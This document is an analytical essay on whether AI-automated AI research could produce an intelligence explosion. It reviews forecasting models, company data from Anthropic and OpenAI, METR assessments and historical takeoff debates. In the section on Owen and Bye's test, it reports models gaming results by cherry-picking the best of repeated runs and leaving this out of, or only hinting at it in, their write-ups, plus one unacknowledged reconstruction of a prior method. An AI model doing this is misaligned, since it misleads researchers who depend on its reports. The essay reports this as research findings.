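The hoped-for solution to the data bottleneck is synthetic data, which AI systems generate. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the optimistic view that AI capable of doing its own research would, within a few months, produce the data and practice environments for its successors. But a model that trains repeatedly on its own writing tends to get worse, which researchers call model collapse, so something outside the model has to separate good output from bad.

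A computer can check an answer in mathematics or programming by verifying the proof or running the code, and models have improved quickly by practising on such problems. AI research is partly like this, because an agent can change a training program and see whether the result improves. In biology, checking an answer may require a slow laboratory experiment with noisy results. Data limits might therefore leave the loop running while they hold back other abilities, including some that a developer would need to turn better AI into power.

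Work that is hard to automate could also slow the loop. If people still had to do 5 percent of the work at human speed, infinitely fast AI on the other 95 percent would make the whole job only 20 times as fast. Benjamin Jones models research of all kinds this way in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. In his model, the gain depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

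A twentyfold speedup, with two decades of progress in a year, would still be an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it. Hard-to-automate tasks would prevent one only if they took up a larger share of the work or if people had to keep doing them for a long time. Fast automation elsewhere could offset the effect of these tasks, as in the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. Chan and colleagues concede that no good data show which tasks will stay difficult. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

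Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* is more pessimistic about the friction. It argues that AI becomes central to AI development, but that every addition of compute and agents brings more loss and repetition, because a leading system has many parts that must work together. Progress would then be closer to linear than exponential. The argument is plausible for large engineering projects, but without an estimate of how fast the losses grow, it can't show that they would outweigh the gains.

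### Long training runs and crowded laboratories

The time needed for training runs could also limit how fast the loop goes, because extra researchers don't make the chips faster. Developers might get round this by improving finished models, or by using gains in training efficiency to shorten the runs.

Forethought modelled shorter training runs by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubled. By its rough estimate, about one software doubling in six would then go towards shortening runs. The estimated chance of fitting three years of AI progress into one hardly changed, staying a little below 60 percent. But Forethought assumed that developers can keep shortening runs for as long as they need to. If runs reach a minimum length, training time would matter more than Forethought estimated. Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, for example,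 that growth could run to infinity only if the time for one turn of the loop rapidly approached zero.

The number of researchers who can work at once may also be limited. The standard growth equation has no such limit, so a large enough workforce could in theory produce any amount of progress in ten minutes. Trammell (2026) uses the example of a robot factory to argue against this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds.

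Trammell adds "parallelization technology" to the equation, meaning the tools for dividing research among many workers, coordinating them and combining their results. Examples include software that coordinates a team of AI agents and an accurate simulator of the factory, which would let engineers test many changes at once. In Trammell's model, either the supply of researchers or the quality of these tools limits research, whichever is scarcer.

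If the tools improve at least as fast as the workforce grows, r decides the outcome as before. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows, but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. An r above 1 therefore no longer guarantees a self-sustaining explosion on fixed inputs, though an r below 1 still rules it out.

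Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies start with everything the first copy knew, without years of education, and they can share code and experimental records. Trammell therefore expects the switch from human to automated research to cause a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers might eventually train more varied teams.

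Nobody has measured how fast such tools improve. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording when extra agents start to repeat one another's work. Until someone does this, Chan and colleagues' estimate of millions of automated researchers is little help in predicting how much faster research would go.

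### Naam's case against an explosion

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress, but argues that on current data the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Smith (2026) summarises the supporting arguments in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*: AI can automate only short pieces of research, gains in capability bring diminishing gains in speed, steady progress requires exponentially more money and compute, and progress shows no sign of accelerating.

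Naam's last point, that AI progress has not accelerated, is the weakest. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability around 2024, when developers released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The acceleration may be confined largely to programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It also coincided with a new kind of model, so it isn't proof that AI was speeding up its own development. But if progress has accelerated, Naam cannot use a lack of acceleration as evidence against the loop.

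Naam's point about rising costs has better support. Smith describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who also doubt that an explosion is likely. They find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. Their findings come from a period when developers had to pay for every additional researcher. Under full automation, better software would provide more research labour on the chips a developer already owns, but no additional chips. The argument's strength therefore depends on whether labour can replace compute.

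The limits of present systems may not last. In a reply that Smith quotes, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points to mathematics, where AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in the field, in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research is similar, because persistence and wide knowledge can turn up many easy improvements and experiments can check them. The comparison is weaker for improvements that only a very large training run can convincingly test, because such a run could take three months on thousands of chips and checking a proof does not.

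Naam links to the economic model by Cunningham and colleagues for the figure of five to ten times. Chan and colleagues cite the same work when they write that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably approaching it. Cunningham and Whitfill, two of the nine economists who built the model, explain in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, why it can support such different readings. They call its calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They are least sure how much a more capable AI model speeds up algorithmic progress, which determines the strength of the loop. They do not find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks they considered overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

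A gap of five to ten times is also less reassuring because automation could close it. Better AI speeds up research more when it does more of the work. To the extent that Naam's figure reflects research in which people still do much of the work, it describes the loop before the automation that is supposed to strengthen it. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and, like the economists, asks for better data.

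In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam doubts that large numbers of AI agents working in parallel would make AI dramatically more capable. This is the better objection to a sudden explosion, because no one can rebut it with the historical estimates of r, which come from research communities that were tiny compared with the automated workforce Chan and colleagues imagine.

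### How large an acceleration?

Forethought combines several of these uncertainties in one forecast. It starts when a developer replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. It assumes the stock of chips stays constant from then on. A computer draws random values for four inputs, calculates how software would improve, and repeats this many times.

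| Input | Range | Median | Where the values come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times | Small surveys, thought experiments and a simple economic model |
| Returns to research effort at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | Data on computer vision, with five adjustments |
| Possible efficiency gain before software reaches its limits | 10^6 to 10^16 | 10^11 | Comparison with human learning, and guesswork |
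| Doublings in the pace of progress for each doubling of parallel labour | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 | Judgement about duplicated work and the importance of compute |

The initial speed-up sets the starting pace. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1, but r falls with every improvement and reaches zero at the limits of software, so every explosion in the model eventually ends. Forethought estimates about a 60 percent chance that software would deliver more than three years of AI progress in less than a year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would deliver more than ten years' worth. The chances of the same progress within four months are 40 and 10 percent. For scale, three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT. Thirty years of progress in one year would require a fundamentally new approach to AI.

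"Years of AI progress" here means progress at recent rates from software and chips together. Forethought assumes that each has contributed half, so software alone has to make six years of its usual progress to count as three years of AI progress. This split is another assumption that affects the results.

r is the only input that starts from a measured trend, and even its value depends mostly on judgement. Forethought starts from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. It doubles this because more efficient training also produces more capable systems, then raises it to 4 to account for improvements made after training. It then lowers the figure to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer exploit ever larger training runs, and to 1.2 because software would already be closer to its limits.

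The dispute about compute concerns the step from 4 to 3, where Forethought makes only a mild correction. It argues that the largest experiments have grown along with the supply of chips, so developers never gained the ability to run many more of them. If Forethought had instead divided by three at that step, as Ho and Whitfill's calculation suggests, the chain would have ended at about 0.5. With the same relative spread of values, the chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump would fall from about 60 percent to about 20 percent. At an r of 0.5, with the other inputs at their medians, software would deliver only a little more than one ordinary year of AI progress in the first year. The size of this one correction is uncertain, and changing it can reduce the projected result from a dramatic explosion to a modest burst.

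The distance to the limits of software is the least certain input. Forethought estimates how much compute a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning, guesses how much more an automated researcher would need, and lists ways learning could be more efficient than the brain's. Even the low end of the resulting range, a millionfold gain, is far larger than any improvement in training efficiency so far. If the limits are much closer, the ten-year outcomes are ruled out first, because they require progress to keep accelerating for the longest time.

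Some assumptions make the forecast too cautious. Developers would probably keep buying chips, which would add to the gains from software. Other assumptions could make it too aggressive. Earlier AI systems might already have found many of the easy improvements before full automation. However, a version of the model that includes this gives somewhat higher odds of a large explosion, partly because it also starts with higher returns and more room for improvement. The forecast also leaves out any pauses to understand a new system, test its safety or get legal advice.

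## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is probably already speeding up AI research, at least at the leading developers. The best outside estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in autumn 2026 as before late 2025, mainly because of AI. That is much less than the eightfold jump in software progress that Forethought guessed full automation would bring, but no developer has reached full automation. It is much harder to tell whether the current speed-up is the beginning of a self-sustaining acceleration. Companies hold most of the relevant data, and they tend to publish what is easiest to count.

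### Counting code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of the code added to its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to an October 2026 securities filing, covered by the news site Infobae in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

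A multiple that jumps from 8 to 45 from one quarter to the next can't be tracking research progress closely, even if the filing counts code somewhat differently. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and ignores quality.

Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of software error a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to spend four years on these fixes, so they did not save it four years of work.

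People also have to review the code, and Anthropic reports that this has become a bottleneck. Google may have the same problem. *递归自我改进* (2026), an overview of self-improving AI from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that AI writes over 75 percent of Google's production code. Yet only 11.9 percent of the proposed code changes there involved little human interaction.

Even a true eightfold gain in coding speed would speed up research by much less than eightfold, because researchers also spend time thinking, reading results and waiting for experiments. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes that half eight times as fast, the whole job goes about 1.8 times as fast.

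### Asking staff, and asking Claude

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with its model Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic asked about the kinds of projects employees would have worked on anyway, to try to exclude the optional work that inflates counts of code.

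Anthropic still expects the true gain was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought hard about the biases in their estimates. People are poor judges of how long a task would have taken them without help. Cunningham and colleagues point to a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues, which found that AI made experienced software developers less productive. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at estimating how much the tools help them. A fourfold rise in one person's output also doesn't make the company progress four times as fast, because colleagues compete for the same chips.

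Anthropic also measured judgement, which matters more for the feedback loop than typing speed. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the AI's or the human's next step was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

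The human was known to have gone wrong at each of these moments. On a second set of 127 moments, where the human's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Claude was therefore becoming useful as a second opinion for a researcher who has gone wrong, but it was far from replacing one who was doing well. The improvement from 51 to 64 percent is still meaningful, because each model faced the same moments.

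In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. This estimate bears more directly on the question, though the ratings came from Anthropic's own models. The rapid rise is more striking than the share itself, because even if AI did a quarter of a fixed amount of work instantly, the whole would go only a third faster.

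### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour. Until June, agents had worked less total time than humans. The median member of the research organisation was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay.

An agent may accomplish less in an hour than a researcher would. Agents can spend hours on a dead end, and a researcher who runs four of them at once may throw away the work of three. OpenAI also found that the number of experiments per experimenter reached a record in August. But its supply of chips had grown significantly too, and researchers with more chips would run more experiments even without AI's help.

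OpenAI's other measures are better indicators of how far automation has gone. It sorted its agents' work using Epoch AI's list of more than sixty AI research tasks, from choosing projects to reporting results. Agents were doing more of every kind of work than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

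OpenAI concludes that it has built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In one example reported by The Decoder, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol ran the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction. OpenAI said this saved researchers several weeks. This is AI research done by AI, though the 81-page technical document that accompanied the models does not mention Sol's part in Luna's training.

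### Giving AI a whole research project

Outside tests show more clearly what AI can do without help. They confirm the developers' claims about engineering and problems where the AI tries to improve a score. On one of Anthropic's tests, where a model tries to make a small training program run faster, the average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. The outside tests have less of the structure that makes such tasks easy to practise on.

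Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as SDPO, a technique people had recently invented in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They chose two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, that had never seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

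On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and adjusting for this reduces the figure to 15 percent. That small gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting the one that happened to score best. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model in training). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A developer that relied on such researchers would have to check everything they did, which would use up much of the time they saved.

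Newer models did better, but the SDPO paper was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the best score with a partial reconstruction of SDPO, which it did not acknowledge. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and stopped after several bad results. Owen and Bye infer that having ideas and carrying them out are both still obstacles. But their test covers only one human invention, and SDPO may be unusually hard or easy to rediscover.

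Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set an even less structured task. They found two research teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. They gave an AI agent each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 to run the model, and further credit for experiments. Each team then graded the agent's paper on its question as if reviewing it for the conference.

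The agents, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help. Their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents proposed ideas much like those of the human authors but dismissed them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, never got an acceptance, and mostly responded by adding caveats.

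Repeating one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, so the first agent's software probably didn't cause them. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a small sample. But reviewer bias doesn't explain why the agent left half its budget unspent on a paper it had identified as inadequate.

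At Anthropic, Claude agents did better than two human researchers on the open problem of how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and built the scoring system. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

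The scoring system probably explains much of the difference. With a reliable score, an agent can try hundreds of variations and keep whatever works, but it may still find nothing very new. When the AI company Prime Intellect had agents without internet access compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, none came up with a fundamentally new method.

A large speed-up is still possible. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that major new ideas arrive years apart. If so, a laboratory whose staff choose the directions while agents do the rest could move much faster, even though the agents would fail on their own. The tests are good evidence that AI research was not fully automated by summer 2026. Finding out how much partial automation helps requires looking at the models the laboratories produce.

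### Is progress itself faster?

The most thorough attempt to answer this question is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on model performance, chips, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They measured capability with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score.

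METR concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

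*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up over the next year.

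Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests that the same trend may instead be due to Anthropic getting the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI agents with that acceleration, because the agents of the time were not good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace of improvement also roughly doubled.

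This fits some of METR's own results. The speed-up is only 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from all developers, as one would expect if Anthropic was partly catching up. METR suggests other reasons for the gap, such as Anthropic tuning its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If reasoning training caused the change, Anthropic's progress should continue at its new, faster rate, whereas the rate should keep rising if AI is increasingly doing the research.

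### OpenAI's loss record

Another kind of evidence is OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Better predictions therefore mean a lower loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

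Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is useful here because it does not depend on the later training that teaches models to reason. A late start on that training therefore could not cause a sudden fall in loss.

The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which OpenAI had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. From then on it fell by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity improved by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 14 percent a year in the second. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to compute and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

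But AI need not be the cause. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the break matches what people in the field already knew about OpenAI. The company had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. Then, in about March 2026, it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then it also had far more chips than its last successful large run had needed, so it could scale up several times in quick succession. On this account, OpenAI was releasing a backlog of work done mostly by human researchers. gw does not insist that this is true, but says it is the explanation that others would have to do better than.

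This rival explanation is strong. OpenAI could help settle the matter by publishing the training compute for each of the 13 models. If compute rose steeply as the loss fell, AI would explain little of the fall. If the slope stayed this steep through 2027, it would be hard to attribute to research from before 2026, because a backlog eventually runs out.

The ECI and a second capability index show no break at OpenAI to match the sevenfold change in the slope of the loss, so that change does not mean AI capabilities are improving seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's tentative explanation that a model with better pretraining might gain less from thinking at length, which would hide some of the improvement. Benchmarks are also becoming less informative. METR researchers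 warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they grow.

AI is probably contributing to faster progress, but how much is very uncertain. METR's figure of 80 percent is the only direct estimate, and it is a guess about one company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Google DeepMind's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists the equivalent thresholds as not reached.

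### Fifteen percent per point

A developer can progress twice as fast with AI's help without having a self-sustaining loop. Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the loop would have to be. In their model, holding compute fixed, progress accelerates if three factors multiply to more than 1:

- **The return to research.** This is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, the same ratio as r. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1.
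- **The effect of better AI on research effort.** This is the proportional increase in effort from one more point on the ECI. Call it x. Nobody has measured it well.
- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points to the ECI.

The condition is 1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x has to exceed about 0.15. One point of capability is the difference between two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. To gain one point, a developer has to raise efficiency by about 15 percent. Because ideas get harder to find, it then needs about 15 percent more research effort to keep up the same pace. The loop sustains itself if the extra point supplies at least that much effort.

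Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from the staff poll. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineering at all. If AI raised research effort fourfold over those 16 points, the gain was about 9 percent per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. They think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and even that gives a figure well short of 15 percent. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point.

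The conclusion is less certain than the arithmetic because an average over 16 points hides any recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that the effect has been growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 points, it would have averaged 19 percent per point, which is above the threshold.

The threshold could also be wrong. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, but in a newer estimate covering all stages of training, efficiency rises tenfold a year. The return to research would then be about 2 and the threshold a little over 7 percent, so 9 percent would be enough. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to AI coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. If that means research effort has been growing much faster than threefold a year, the return is lower and the threshold higher.

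A second method in the same paper, based on spending, gives a less favourable picture of the loop. Older data suggest that one ECI point is worth as much as running 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. But research also depends on people and experiments. If AI researchers contribute in proportion to their share of total research spending, then even at the 30 percent figure, a developer would have to spend about half of its research budget on running them before one more point raised total effort by 15 percent. No developer has published what share of its research budget it spends this way.

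### What the later evidence changes

The calibration dates from 15 September 2026, but the fourfold gain comes from a poll taken in March, before METR's assessment, OpenAI's loss record and Owen and Bye's test. METR's result is a rough check on that figure, because it starts from measured progress rather than opinions.

Suppose software and compute each used to supply half of Anthropic's progress, and AI has sped up only the software half. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI has added about 0.7 times the old overall pace. Software progress would then have risen from 0.5 to 1.2 times that pace, making it about 2.4 times as fast as before. That works out to about 6 percent per point if the speedup was spread over 16 points, or about 12 percent if it all came in the last 8.

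The same calculation with METR's outlying figures of 1.3 and 3 times gives about 5 and 20 percent over the last 8 points. The calculation also assumes that doubling research effort doubles the speed of software progress. If AI researchers duplicate one another's work, effort must have grown by more than 2.4 times to produce this result, and the figure per point would be higher. So the new evidence doesn't show that the loop has passed the threshold, but we can be less confident that the loop is far below it.

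In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought similarly takes METR's findings as a strong reason to expect full automation sooner, but only a moderate reason to think progress would keep accelerating afterwards.

The present acceleration could also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will help with some parts of training more than others, and that progress will come in "growth spurts" as a result. AI is likely to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a program run faster on a given chip. Some of these improvements have a low limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. After these gains, progress depends on the parts AI cannot yet improve, such as the basic design of the models, where testing an idea takes far more resources.

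Even if the acceleration lasts, it may be narrow. The METR estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and Cunningham and colleagues think rapid progress in everything is less likely in the near term than rapid progress in programming and mathematics alongside much slower progress in messier fields.

### What developers could publish

Much of this uncertainty concerns numbers that developers have or could collect. Cunningham and colleagues list the data that would help most:

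| Unknown | What a developer could publish |
|---|---|
| How fast algorithmic efficiency is growing | Training compute for models released since 2024; efficiency gains at several sizes of model |
| How fast research effort is growing | Staff numbers by role and seniority; yearly spending on people, experiments and running AI for research |
| Whether extra researchers can make up for a lack of chips | Managers' estimates of progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both; ideally, trials that assign these at random |
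| How much AI contributes | The share of technical advances that AI produced; randomised trials of how much a more capable model raises productivity |

The survey of managers would cost almost nothing. Randomised trials would be expensive, though a developer could reduce the cost by varying how much AI labour each team gets instead of how many people.

Some of these figures are commercially sensitive. Anthropic told METR that its redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers", and a detailed account of what makes research faster would do that. But totals reveal much less than methods do. OpenAI published four years of loss data, and Anthropic responded with its own curve in December 2026. A yearly breakdown of research spending between people, experiments and AI would reveal little about how to build a better model, and it would fill the largest gap in the calibration.

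## Would progress be gradual and shared, or would one developer pull far ahead?

Faster AI progress would give one developer unusual power only if its rivals fell behind. That would happen if the leader sped up first and its rivals couldn't copy its methods in time. Recently, rivals seem to have taken between a few months and a year to copy a leader's methods. A lead of a few months makes a modest difference at today's pace, but it could make a large difference during an intelligence explosion.

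### A brain in a box in a basement

The dispute began in late 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of their predictions, quotes Yudkowsky's forecast of "a fast, local increase in capability". He meant that one AI would become far more capable than anything else within weeks or hours, and could soon deliver technology that would take people decades to develop.

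*Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky 2008) gave reasons to expect a sudden jump in AI capability even without recursive self-improvement. Humans share about 95 percent of their DNA with chimpanzees but can do vastly more, which hints that general intelligence has a threshold. Computing power had also grown beyond what AI researchers knew how to use, so a better design might suddenly use a lot of idle capacity. The second argument is weaker now, because developers use nearly all the chips they can get.

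In *Test Near, Apply Far*, Yudkowsky's opponent Robin Hanson (2008) distrusted concepts invented for the distant future but never tested on familiar cases. In familiar cases, innovation comes from many contributors who trade with and copy one another. When the two debated again in 2011, Yudkowsky pictured the first self-improving AI as "a brain in a box in a basement". Hanson compared this to James Bond villains who invent a whole arsenal on a private island.

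The two disagreed most about whether AI projects could share their gains. In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, Yudkowsky argued that AI designs at the time were too different. If two AIs each learn what an apple is, each stores the concept in a form the other cannot read. An improvement to one AI's code is likewise much easier to use in that AI than to sell for use in a system written differently. He therefore expected improvements, and the further gains that build on them, to stay within the project that made them.

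Hanson replied that new technologies start out in many varieties, as cars did when some ran on steam, and then converge on a few standards. Developers who share standards can also share improvements, and those who start from scratch on their own rarely beat them. Hanson also thought that a mind's power comes mostly from its large stock of knowledge and routines, and only a little from its basic design. He compared this to New York, which is powerful because of everything in it, while a better-planned city in the desert would attract few people. Twenty deep insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, and Hanson considered even that nowhere near enough for a basement project to overtake the world. Yudkowsky thought that one or two insights might be enough, since humans had surpassed chimpanzees with almost the same brain.

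In the three earlier jumps in growth that Hanson described at the 2011 debate, the first mover did best where copying was hardest. The first humans displaced their rivals, who had little opportunity to share the humans' technology or work with them. Farming spread about half by farmers taking over territory and half by their neighbours copying them. In the Industrial Revolution, Edinburgh gained something from being early and northern Europe gained more, but they needed each other's goods and other places could copy them.

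So far, events have supported Hanson's doubt that a small team in a basement could pull far ahead. The leading developers employ thousands of people, buy enormous numbers of chips, and train broadly similar models on what humanity has written. Yudkowsky also conceded in 2008 that it would count somewhat against his view if programmers pushed an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability, which is roughly what has happened. But he expected the steep rise to begin once AI could do its own AI theory, and in the outside tests of summer 2026 it could not yet do that reliably. The past 18 years are therefore limited evidence about what happens next.

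Yudkowsky made another objection, which holds even if Hanson is right about sharing. He said it is much easier to argue that AI systems won't race ahead of one another than that they won't collectively race ahead of people. A shared explosion could prevent any one developer from winning and still leave everyone else unable to keep up.

### Slow takeoff

The takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and people use "fast" and "slow" to describe it in different ways. Bostrom's slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days, according to a summary by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) instead defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

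Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, roughly six times the present rate. A slow takeoff of this kind could begin and end within about a decade. Bostrom would call it moderate. It would leave governments little time to pass a law, see how it works and correct it.

Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. He argued that somebody will therefore build slightly worse AI first, and that this AI would already bring almost as much growth and military power as the best AI could. Whoever took the lead after that would face rivals with nearly equal systems. An AI that could have overpowered the world of 2018 might have no great advantage in the world that eventually builds it. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff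 Speeds*.

In a response recorded in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky accepted that every technology has precursors but denied that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology must have even 10 percent of the impact. For example, early nuclear piles that fell just short of a self-sustaining reaction produced hardly any power. He also could not think of an earlier company with 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. Nuclear weapons are also hard to square with Christiano's view, because no slightly worse bomb had prepared the world for them.

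Christiano had answered the chimpanzee example by pointing out that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. Developers try to make AI useful at every stage, so its usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that a small change to a chimpanzee-like brain had opened up a huge range of new abilities, so such changes exist, and AI researchers might come across one.

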